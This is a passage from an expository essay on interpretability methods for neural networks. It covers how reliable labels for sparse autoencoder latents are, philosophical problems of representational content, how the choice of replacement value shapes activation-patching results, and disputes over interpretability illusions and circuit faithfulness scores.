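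A latent may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it behaves differently on them, in which case the change in score is informative. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but they also compared two general collections of web text, the Pile and C4. The ten highest-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten highest-scoring on C4 overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict, which is hard to explain by subject matter. The study examines how reliable the scores are and leaves open whether a high score indicates a good label. The intraclass correlation can also be low because the latents in a sample are all about equally easy to label, so a low value doesn't prove that any particular label is wrong.

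### Harder tests

Researchers can search for near-misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses "harder negatives", texts on which a latent does not fire but a similar one does. For the French unit, a similar latent for Spanish would lead the researcher to Spanish text. This works only if the dictionary contains a suitable similar latent, and dictionaries change from one training run to the next.

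Another way to test a label is to write new texts that fit it and see whether the latent fires on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two labels on Neuronpedia that failed this test. One described a latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The latent responded to code in the programming language Dart. The other label was "third-person singular verbs", but the latent actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fitted the evidence because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

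*SAEExplainer* presents these two cases to show the advantages of its labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such mistakes are. The test can also miss labels that are too narrow. If a latent responds to all Dart code but its label mentions only one Dart library, every text written from the label may activate the latent, and the label will look perfect.

Even good negatives don't test a label if the scorer can recognize them without it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for latents of GPT-2 small. Each of the twenty firing passages is 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token, which is always marked. In the five silent passages, the marks are in the same places every time and almost never on the ninth token. A scorer could therefore do well using only the positions of the marks. Simulation held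 up much better. Across 49 latents, the average correlation was 0.331 when scorers used the real labels and 0.013 when they used shuffled ones, so they were getting real information from the labels.

The scoring rule can also fail to detect a label's error. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features, for which a program sets the correct answer in advance. Each feature activates strongly in one kind of scene, moderately in another and not at all in a third. The experiment compares a correct label with one that differs only in swapping the strong and moderate scenes. Both labels are right about when the feature is active.

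The measure is the fraction of features for which the correct label scores higher than the wrong one. Ties count as half, so a method that always scored the two labels equally would get 0.5. DAME, a scoring method that takes activation strength into account, beat yes/no detection by 0.42 and a version of fuzzing by 0.76. The fraction can't exceed 1, so detection reached at most 0.58 and fuzzing at most 0.24. This means fuzzing gave the wrong label the higher score more often than it did the right one.

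### Labels without example texts

All these tests concern what makes a unit fire, but a label can also describe the unit's effect on the model's output. These labels have the advantage that their alternatives are often explicit. If a neuron raises the probability of one particular next token, the alternatives are the other tokens in the model's fixed vocabulary.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular token. It suggests that they may escape the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues described, since such a neuron is likely to promote its token in any context. The paper also drew the examples for each neuron from at least two different parts of the Pile, but it concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. Even a precise output label can leave a neuron's role unclear. A neuron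 that promotes the token "le" might be involved in producing French, Spanish or Italian, because all three languages have that word.

Researchers have also trained language models to write a label directly from a unit's direction. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a model the direction in place of a word's embedding and ask which inputs activate that direction. They trained several explainers on Neuronpedia's labels for latents of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on held-out latents.

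When the explainer was Llama 3.1 8B itself, a language model judge rated the agreement between the explainer's labels and Neuronpedia's at 76.2 out of 100. Copying the label of the most similar latent in the training data scored 58.5, and prompting the same model without training scored 40.1. The method also generalized to directions that weren't SAE latents. On whole activations, it got a simulation score of 49.7, compared with 38.9 for copying the nearest label.

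The 76.2 score measures agreement with existing labels. If those labels came from a process that never compared French with Spanish, an explainer can learn to reproduce them without learning which language is right. Simulation compares a label with the unit's actual activity. On that measure, the trained explainer scored 45.1 and the Neuronpedia labels 43.3, so the explainer is about as good as the labels it learned from, and neither predicts activations especially well. The explainer had the most difficulty with explicit contrasts. Its simulation score fell to 32.0 when Li and colleagues gave it the difference between the activations from two prompts that differed in a single respect.

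### Rabbits, horses and flies

Philosophers faced the same problem with minds and languages long before anyone raised it about neural networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a representation represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A theory of *content* answers this question. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends separating the content, which is what a system represents, from the *vehicle*, which is the part of the system that represents it. A unit is a vehicle, and the feature someone assigns to it is a content.

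In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist with no dictionary who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the example to neural networks. "Gavagai" could refer to the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in a certain position. Similarly, an image classifier whose training photographs always showed wolves in snow may output "wolf" in response to snow. Demichelis concludes that our interpretations of such systems will always be partial.

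The wolf example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A photograph of a wolf on grass and a photograph of snow with no wolf are both near-misses, and we would learn a good deal about what the classifier was using by testing it on them.

In Quine's harder case, "gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit parts" rather than "rabbit". Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so pointing can't distinguish the two translations. Some labels for units are related in this way. A unit that fires on exactly the even numbers also fires on exactly the numbers whose last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so no input could help us choose between those descriptions. Even if we discovered that the unit gets its information from a part of the model that processes only final digits, people could still disagree about whether it represents the digit or uses the digit to represent evenness. This disagreement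 wouldn't affect any prediction about when the unit fires, so a researcher who only wants such predictions can ignore it.

Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem* concerns how a mental state can be mistaken. If a mental state represents whatever causes it, and both horses and cows on a dark night cause people to think "horse", then the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night". A person who had that thought while looking at a cow on a dark night would be right. People can make mistakes, so any theory of content that makes them impossible is wrong.

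Labels have this problem whenever they fit imperfectly. If the French unit occasionally fires on Latin legal phrases such as *habeas corpus*, it may represent French and sometimes misfire, or it may represent "French or legal Latin" and work perfectly. Scores alone can't show which is true. A labeller can turn every apparent misfire into a success by adding another "or" to the label, but the result will fit the record exactly and be useless for new texts. Fodor's solution was that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, whereas horses would cause them even if cows didn't. It is not obvious how to check for that asymmetry in a network.

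In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at a pellet moved past them in the right way. The cells might signal a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. In a pond, a small dark moving thing is usually a fly, and therefore food, so a frog can live on flies without its cells having to distinguish among the three.

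### What could narrow the choice

Chalmers (2025) sets out two conditions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and most theories of content rely on one or both. On the *information condition*, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. A labeller who looks at the texts that activate a unit relies on this condition. On the *use condition*, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. A researcher who boosts a unit and finds that the model starts talking about cats relies on the use condition.

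Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough alone to determine content. Information works well for perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for those, but often leaves several contents possible. Changing what counts as "the relevant conditions" for the information condition can also change the content.

Teleological theories base a signal's content on the conditions under which the system evolved or learned. This gives a natural explanation of mistakes, since a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong because its ancestors survived by catching flies, not pellets. But those flies were also food, and they were small, dark and moving, so the evolutionary record fits "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing". Teleological theorists disagree about which to choose. Ruth Millikan's approach favours "food" because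 the frog needs the signal to get food, while Karen Neander's favours "small dark moving thing" because that is what the cells respond to.

Nobody can replay the lives of a frog's ancestors, but researchers who have a network's training data can search it for French text without italics and italics without French. If there are plenty of both, training could have separated the two properties. If all the French was in italics, asking what the unit was for in training doesn't help us choose between the two readings.

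Structural theories try to determine the content of a system's states from the relations among them. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tests how far this can go. The paper measures the ambiguity of a representation R with Shannon's conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once we know R.

The test used small networks that classify handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit. Lässig shuffled the ten output neurons and kept only a table of how similar each neuron's incoming weights were to every other neuron's. A program tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the ten digits to the neurons and chose the one that made the table best match an average table from five networks with known assignments.

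In networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training, this matching identified every neuron correctly. In networks with ordinary training it identified 38%, compared with 10% by guessing. Both kinds of network were about equally good at recognizing digits, so a network's performance doesn't show how ambiguous its neurons are by this measure. Lässig also repeated the matching with fewer neurons from the dropout networks. With only two, accuracy fell to chance, because the first neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first.

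The perfect score is relative to a list of ten digits and to reference networks that had learned the same task. It shows that relations can distinguish the neuron for 3 from the neuron for 8, but not that the neuron for 3 represents the number three rather than a shape with two open curves. Lässig widened the alternatives somewhat by testing whether a decoder that saw only the output weights could tell if a network had learned from digits or from pictures of clothing. Its accuracy was 99.8% for dropout networks and 84.3% for the others.

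The use condition is probably the most practical way to choose between readings. In Nicholas Shea's version, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state has the content that explains how the system succeeds at its task. If later layers use the French unit's signal to choose French word endings, "French" explains the model's success in a way that "italics" doesn't, even if the two coincide in every text anyone has checked.

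Chalmers describes a case where the information in a network's activations and the way the network uses them support the same interpretation. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, and trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations. The probes could detect whether a black piece was on a given square. When the team altered the activations so that a black piece would read as white, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

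That is strong evidence that the network tracks the board, but it doesn't settle how best to describe what the network tracks. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked much better when they classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. "Black" and "mine" pick out the same pieces on every second turn, so only a comparison across turns can distinguish the two readings.

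Jacqueline Harding has turned the philosophical criteria into tests for networks. She requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, as well as carry information and be used. According to Williams and colleagues, she also argues that iterative null-space projection, an established technique, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. The technique repeatedly trains a linear probe for a property and deletes the direction the probe found. If French and italics usually occur together, deleting the directions that predict French may also delete much of the information about italics. A researcher who then sees the model get worse at French menus won't know whether it was missing information about French or about italics.

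## Testing a feature by intervention: the result depends on the replacement value

To switch off a unit, an experimenter has to replace its value with another, and her choice determines what she is comparing the model with.

To measure what a set of units S contributes on an input x, she runs the model twice. The *clean* run is normal. In the other run, she overwrites the activations of S with a replacement value b and lets the rest of the network carry on from there. The effect of S is the drop in some output score m:

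$$\Delta_b(S) = m(x) - m(x \mid S \leftarrow b)$$

A common score is the *margin*, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A margin of 3.5 means the model gives the correct token about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Dividing Δ by the clean margin gives a relative effect. When the relative effect is 1, the two tokens are equally probable after the intervention, and when it is above 1, the wrong token is more probable.

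The experimenter therefore chooses two contrasts. One is the wrong token, which works like a foil, and the other is b.

### What each replacement value asks

Suppose a model is continuing a French sentence. The score m is the margin between a French next word and its English translation, and the French unit contributes to it in simple proportion:

$$m = 1 + 0.5a$$

The unit's activation a is 6 on this sentence, so the clean margin is 4 and the effect of writing in b is 0.5(6 − b). The activations below are invented, but they show how much depends on b:

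| Replacement value b | Question it answers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the unit had been off? | 3.0 |
| Average over English web pages (0.2) | What if the unit had its usual value for web text? | 2.9 |
| Average over French articles (5.8) | What if the unit had its usual value for French? | 0.1 |
| Value from an unrelated input, such as an English recipe (0) | What if the unit had been reading that recipe? | 3.0 |
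| Value from a matched input, the same sentence in Spanish | What if the unit had been reading Spanish rather than French? | 3.0 if the unit is silent on Spanish, 0 if it responds equally to both |

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but it has no special meaning for most units. A neuron whose activation is normally near 2.5 is in an unusual state at zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for SAE latents, whose default value is 0.

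*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that replacing a value with an average leaves in place any information shared by all the texts that were averaged. In the table, the average over French articles removes whatever distinguishes this sentence from other French text, but not the fact that it is French. The average may also be a value that no input produces. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their average is at its centre.

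A replacement value taken from another input is one the unit actually produces, but it may not fit the values of the surrounding units. A matched input, such as the Spanish translation, also keeps the subject matter the same, as a well-chosen foil does.

### Twelve neurons that matter and don't matter

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a case where two replacement values gave completely different results for the same neurons. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on the model Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. Yavuz's experiments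 used smaller models and different neurons, so they don't test Goodfire's result.

In Study 1, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, favouring those with the largest effects when set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no measurable effect.

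The group passed other checks too. The summed effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Subsets that had large effects on one question also had large effects on rephrasings of it. Intervening on a group chosen using the original questions cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. On these results alone, a researcher might well have concluded that these neurons were for recalling capitals.

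Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. Neither choosing a question with the same correct letter nor averaging over the other questions made a difference.

The reason is that these neurons hardly vary. Their median magnitude was 2.53, and their median deviation from their own average on the other questions was 0.12. If the effect on the margin is roughly proportional to the size of the change, a change of 0.12 should have about a twentieth of the effect of a change of 2.53, or a little over 1% of the margin. This is close to what Yavuz measured.

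Both results are correct. The model depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, much as a fire depends on oxygen. But oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down rather than the house next door, because both houses had it. By Lipton's Difference Condition, these neurons likewise don't explain why the model output "Paris" rather than "Stockholm", because their activation is the same in both cases.

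Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones shows that the chosen neurons matter more than most, but it can't show whether they matter because of anything in the question. Yavuz claims only that there is no evidence of question-specific content on the questions tested. The neurons may vary a great deal on other kinds of text.

### Testing every subset

Study 2 used questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the *bridge*. Each of three models knew both facts, combined them correctly and gave the correct answer a clean margin of at least 1 over the bridge on 10 or 11 of the 20 questions.

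For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had on a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". With this matched input, the experiment tests whether the model would have said "Simba" if these neurons had been in the state that goes with that answer. Replacing values with those from another run is called *patching*. An answer *flips* if the model then prefers the bridge to the correct answer.

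Twelve neurons have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, few enough to test them all. Two subsets are *disjoint* if they have no neuron in common.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that flip with all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains that flip with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
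| Flipped chains with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median relative effect on the group's own chain | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median relative effect of the same group on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In most chains, intervening on the 12 neurons changed the answer, but intervening on only four of them, or on a different four, would often have changed it too. The groups were also fairly specific to their own chains, unlike the neurons in Study 1.

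Two disjoint subsets of neurons can each flip the answer when patched without being separate mechanisms. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 when patched. If the clean margin is 2, any five of them flip the answer, so the 12 contain two disjoint groups of five. If the clean margin is 4, a flip takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the clean margin differs.

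Yavuz's results are consistent with this. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a clean margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results and describes this analysis as exploratory. The high-margin chains may also differ from the rest in some other way.

Even a matched input doesn't isolate the bridge completely. When Yavuz patched the neurons with values from an unrelated chain's two-fact question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92% in the median chain. Much of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the correct answer, whatever the new values represent. But patching from the simpler question also raised the bridge's own logit by a median of 4.1, so that patch does more than disturb the correct answer. With that patch, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Leonardo da Vinci" instead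 of "Italy" when asked for the birth country of the painter of the *Mona Lisa*. Setting a separately chosen group of neurons to zero made it answer "France".

These are pilot results by a single author on models with between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The interventions acted only on the last token of the prompt, and each selected group had just one random group for comparison. The selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin alone and didn't check what the model would write after patching each one. The contrast in Study 1 is better supported, because it reappeared when Yavuz repeated the selection on ten new questions.

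### Causes that hide each other

Most tests of this kind assume that if a unit caused an output, removing the unit would have changed the output. Mueller traces this idea to Hume and to David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, and describes cases where it fails.

In a standard example of what philosophers call *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If we remove one throw at a time, the bottle still breaks, so this test identifies neither throw as a cause.

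A network could do the same thing if a later unit has a ceiling. Suppose its output is

$$B = \min(1,\ A_1 + A_2)$$

and both A₁ and A₂ are 1. Setting either to zero leaves B at 1, so each has an effect of 0. Setting both to zero takes B to 0. The effect of the pair is 1, even though the single effects add up to nothing.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes the output. Yavuz's disjoint subsets are different ways to push a model from the right answer to a wrong one, so they aren't direct evidence of overdetermination, which involves several causes already producing the same answer.

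A related problem does occur in language models when one component takes over from another that has been removed. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken it. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over a job when an experimenter removes the heads that normally do it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate for removed ones and named this the Hydra effect.

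Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the amount of compensation varies from input to input, and compare it with a finding from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region of a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the region. A measured effect therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on what the experimenter removed. A small effect may mean that a unit does little, or that other parts of the system compensated for its removal on that input.

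Mueller recommends adding activations as well as removing them. In the example with a ceiling, removing A₁ doesn't change B when A₂ is on, but switching on A₁ when both are off takes B from 0 to 1. If B required both inputs, removing A₁ when both are on would change B, but switching on A₁ alone would not. Researchers can also remove several units together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A single MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which form about 4.7 million pairs. Yavuz could test every combination because the group had only 12 members.

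Causal effects also don't always pass along a chain. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall: a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. Similarly, an early unit may strongly affect a middle unit that strongly affects the output, while the early unit has almost no effect on the output.

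A researcher who scores units only by their effect on the final output will leave out such early units. Mueller re-examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open model. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller then kept the model the same but changed m, the quantity being measured, from the output score to that feature's activation. This revealed earlier features, including detectors for particular numbers and for lists of numbers.

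### States that the network never reaches

A replacement value can also break the network in a way from which we can learn little about its normal operation. Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied this in reverse in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They damaged a prompt, restored one part of the model to the activation it had on the undamaged prompt, and measured how far the model recovered the correct answer.

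Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of changing a prompt. One added random noise to the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt asking where it is. The other replaced those words with "The Colosseum", so that the model still received an ordinary sentence. An influential 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise and concluded that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the measured effect of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, but they found hardly any peak when they swapped the names. Across several versions of the test, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

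Another test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". Adding noise and swapping names identified different attention heads as important. With noise, one head in the first layer appeared to hurt the model's performance, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the head.

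Zhang and Nanda present this as tentative evidence and don't claim that results obtained with noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise did. They recommend swapping tokens because the input is then still the kind of text the model normally handles. Yavuz later found a similar disagreement between the results of replacing values with zeros and replacing them with values from other inputs. Hu and colleagues state as a general principle that any inference about a mechanism depends on the method of measurement.

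### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

Matched inputs don't remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined experiments that patch one direction instead of a whole component. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ is the activation in the other run and v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

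The paper's smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

If x is 1 in the current run and 5 in the other, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first and second units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. This patch takes the difference between the runs in the first unit, which the output ignores, and adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is constant in unpatched runs.

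Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a version of it in GPT-2 small, in the task with John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a direction by looking for patches that change the output in the desired way. The direction was supposed to represent whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and in the residual stream, the main activation that passes from layer to layer. The table gives the average relative fall in the margin, with 100% meaning that the margin reaches zero:

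| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches worked. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP moved the margin slightly the wrong way. The team even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect many MLP layers to contain such a direction and find it implausible that all those layers take part in the task.

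Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so even a good direction can have a large part with no effect. They tested the third unit itself, (0, 0, 1), in the toy network. Only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of this direction affects the output, and patching with that part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The direction that obviously carries the signal therefore keeps 20% of its effect, so it would also count as an illusion.

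The 20% comes from leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the vector adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden values, and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but here it removes it. The same happens for the suspicious direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both vectors have a component along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two vectors in the toy network, which supports the reply, although the 20% doesn't. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles.

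Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. They point out that the relative margin can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with effects of this size could together change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply force one particular answer.

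The −8% is probably the most informative figure in the dispute. Copying the whole MLP activation from a matched prompt puts that layer in a state it really reaches, and the model moved no closer to the other name. This is good evidence that the layer as a whole doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out that two parts of the layer carry this information and cancel out, but they consider it unlikely. Both sides can accept that writing the patched value into the MLP changes the margin, but they disagree about whether the direction therefore helps explain what the model does when nobody intervenes.

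### Scores for whole circuits

The choice of replacement value matters even more when an experimenter overwrites most of a network. To test a circuit, researchers often keep it intact, overwrite everything else, and see how much of the model's margin survives. If S is everything outside the circuit, the score is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\Delta_b(S)}{m(x)}\right)$$

A score of 100 means the margin is the same as in the full model. Miller and colleagues call this kind of score *faithfulness* and found that seemingly minor decisions can change it greatly.

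Miller and colleagues studied the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the John and Mary task. One way to test the circuit is to replace the activations in the rest of the model with activations from sentences that have the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The rest of the model then still contains the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If the replacement values were zeros, the rest of the model would not provide that information, and the test would be harder. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task on which the circuit is scored.

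The experimenter also decides how finely to divide the model, whether to overwrite components or only the connections between them, and which tokens to include. She can damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, in either the circuit or the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by overwriting whole components. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices, so a higher score in one study doesn't show that its circuit is better than another study's.

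### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues take their ranking of claims about refusal from Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Each rung requires evidence that the rungs below it can't supply. In the table, h is an internal representation, h̃ is a replacement value and y records whether the model refuses:

| Rung | What the researcher establishes | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
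|---|---|---|---|
| Association | p(y given h) differs from p(y) | We can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | p(y given do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y) | Writing h̃ here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a particular prompt that the model answered, writing in h̃ gives a refusal | The model would have refused this prompt with h̃ | The same change would work on other prompts |

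The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. The difference matters because an earlier layer might affect both h and refusal, and then h would predict refusal even if changing h had no effect on it.

Label scores belong on the lowest rung because they measure how well a description predicts activations. The experiments in this section are interventions, which belong on the second rung. Two interventions can still disagree, as Yavuz's two tests of the same 12 neurons do. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to measure, and the interventions they allow. For Yavuz's neurons, that means including the replacement value in the claim.

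Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone with the weights can still rerun a prompt with one activation changed to a specified h̃ and find out what the model would have done. But to answer a question such as "Would the model have refused if the request had seemed more harmful to it?", they must first decide which change in the activations amounts to seeming more harmful, and this depends on how they divide the activations into units.

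## Choosing the unit: different methods find different features

Before asking what a unit means, a researcher has to use some method to divide the network into units. A different method might give different units, and this happens even in a network small enough to understand completely.

### Two attributes or four objects

Suppose each of 400 pictures shows a red or blue square or circle, and a network outputs one word for the colour and one for the shape. One layer's activation is two numbers, h = (c, s), where c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The next layer copies c to a unit that determines the colour word and s to a unit that determines the shape word.

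We can describe this layer by two attributes (colour and shape), by four objects (red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle), or by a table that lists the activation for each of the 400 pictures. All three descriptions are correct. The table is useless for a 401st picture, so few people would choose it, but it is harder to choose between attributes and objects. SAE latents can't be negative, so either description takes four of them:

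| | Attributes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per picture | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty, with directions of length 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Connections to the next layer | 4 | 8 |

SAE training minimizes reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, so it favours the objects. A researcher who wants the fewest connections will prefer the attributes. Testing more activations won't help us choose between the two descriptions, because the next layer is linear. For example, the activation (1, 0), which is red with no shape, equals half a red square plus half a red circle, and both descriptions predict the same output for it. Which features the layer has therefore depends on whether we choose to minimize active latents or connections.

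The size of the dictionary matters too. Ten two-valued attributes need 20 latents, with ten active at a time, but they combine to form 1,024 objects, so an SAE with 100 latents can't have one for each object. Sparsity doesn't always favour latents for combinations. If a scene contains three colours and three shapes in every pairing, nine object latents are active but only six attribute latents.

### The network that draws giraffes

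Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, imagines a network that draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers compute what shapes to draw from these numbers, and nothing in them is specific to giraffes. Yet an SAE trained on those layers, with requests for many animals, might well have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might also have one for "fat giraffe".

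The label "giraffe" could get a perfect score, because the latent would fire only on giraffes. But a researcher with only the animal latents would misunderstand how the network draws. If she set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. She would have no reason to expect this from the list of animals.

Language models may be less prone to this problem. The drawing network does the same job on every input, whereas a language model does many jobs, but only a few on any one input. An SAE for a language model has to cover all of them with one dictionary. If it uses a thousand latents for animals when fifty would do, it has fewer left for Latin grammar and computer code, so training may favour using fifty. Whether it does depends on the dictionary's size and the mix of texts, which the researcher chooses.

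Someone could also defend the animal latents as a translation. "Giraffe" is a shorter and clearer description than fifty numbers, and a better unit for an engineer who only wants to know when the network is drawing a giraffe.

The example is a problem for what Lewis Smith called the "strong" feature hypothesis in 2024. The weak hypothesis is that some properties correspond to directions in activation space. The strong hypothesis is that activations consist entirely of such features:

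$$h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here b is a constant, each d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of one real feature, and f<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that feature is present. If this were true of a network, there would be one correct list of features, and an SAE could get it right or wrong. Successful steering supports only the weak hypothesis, and there is some direct evidence against the strong one. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it.

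### Splitting and absorption

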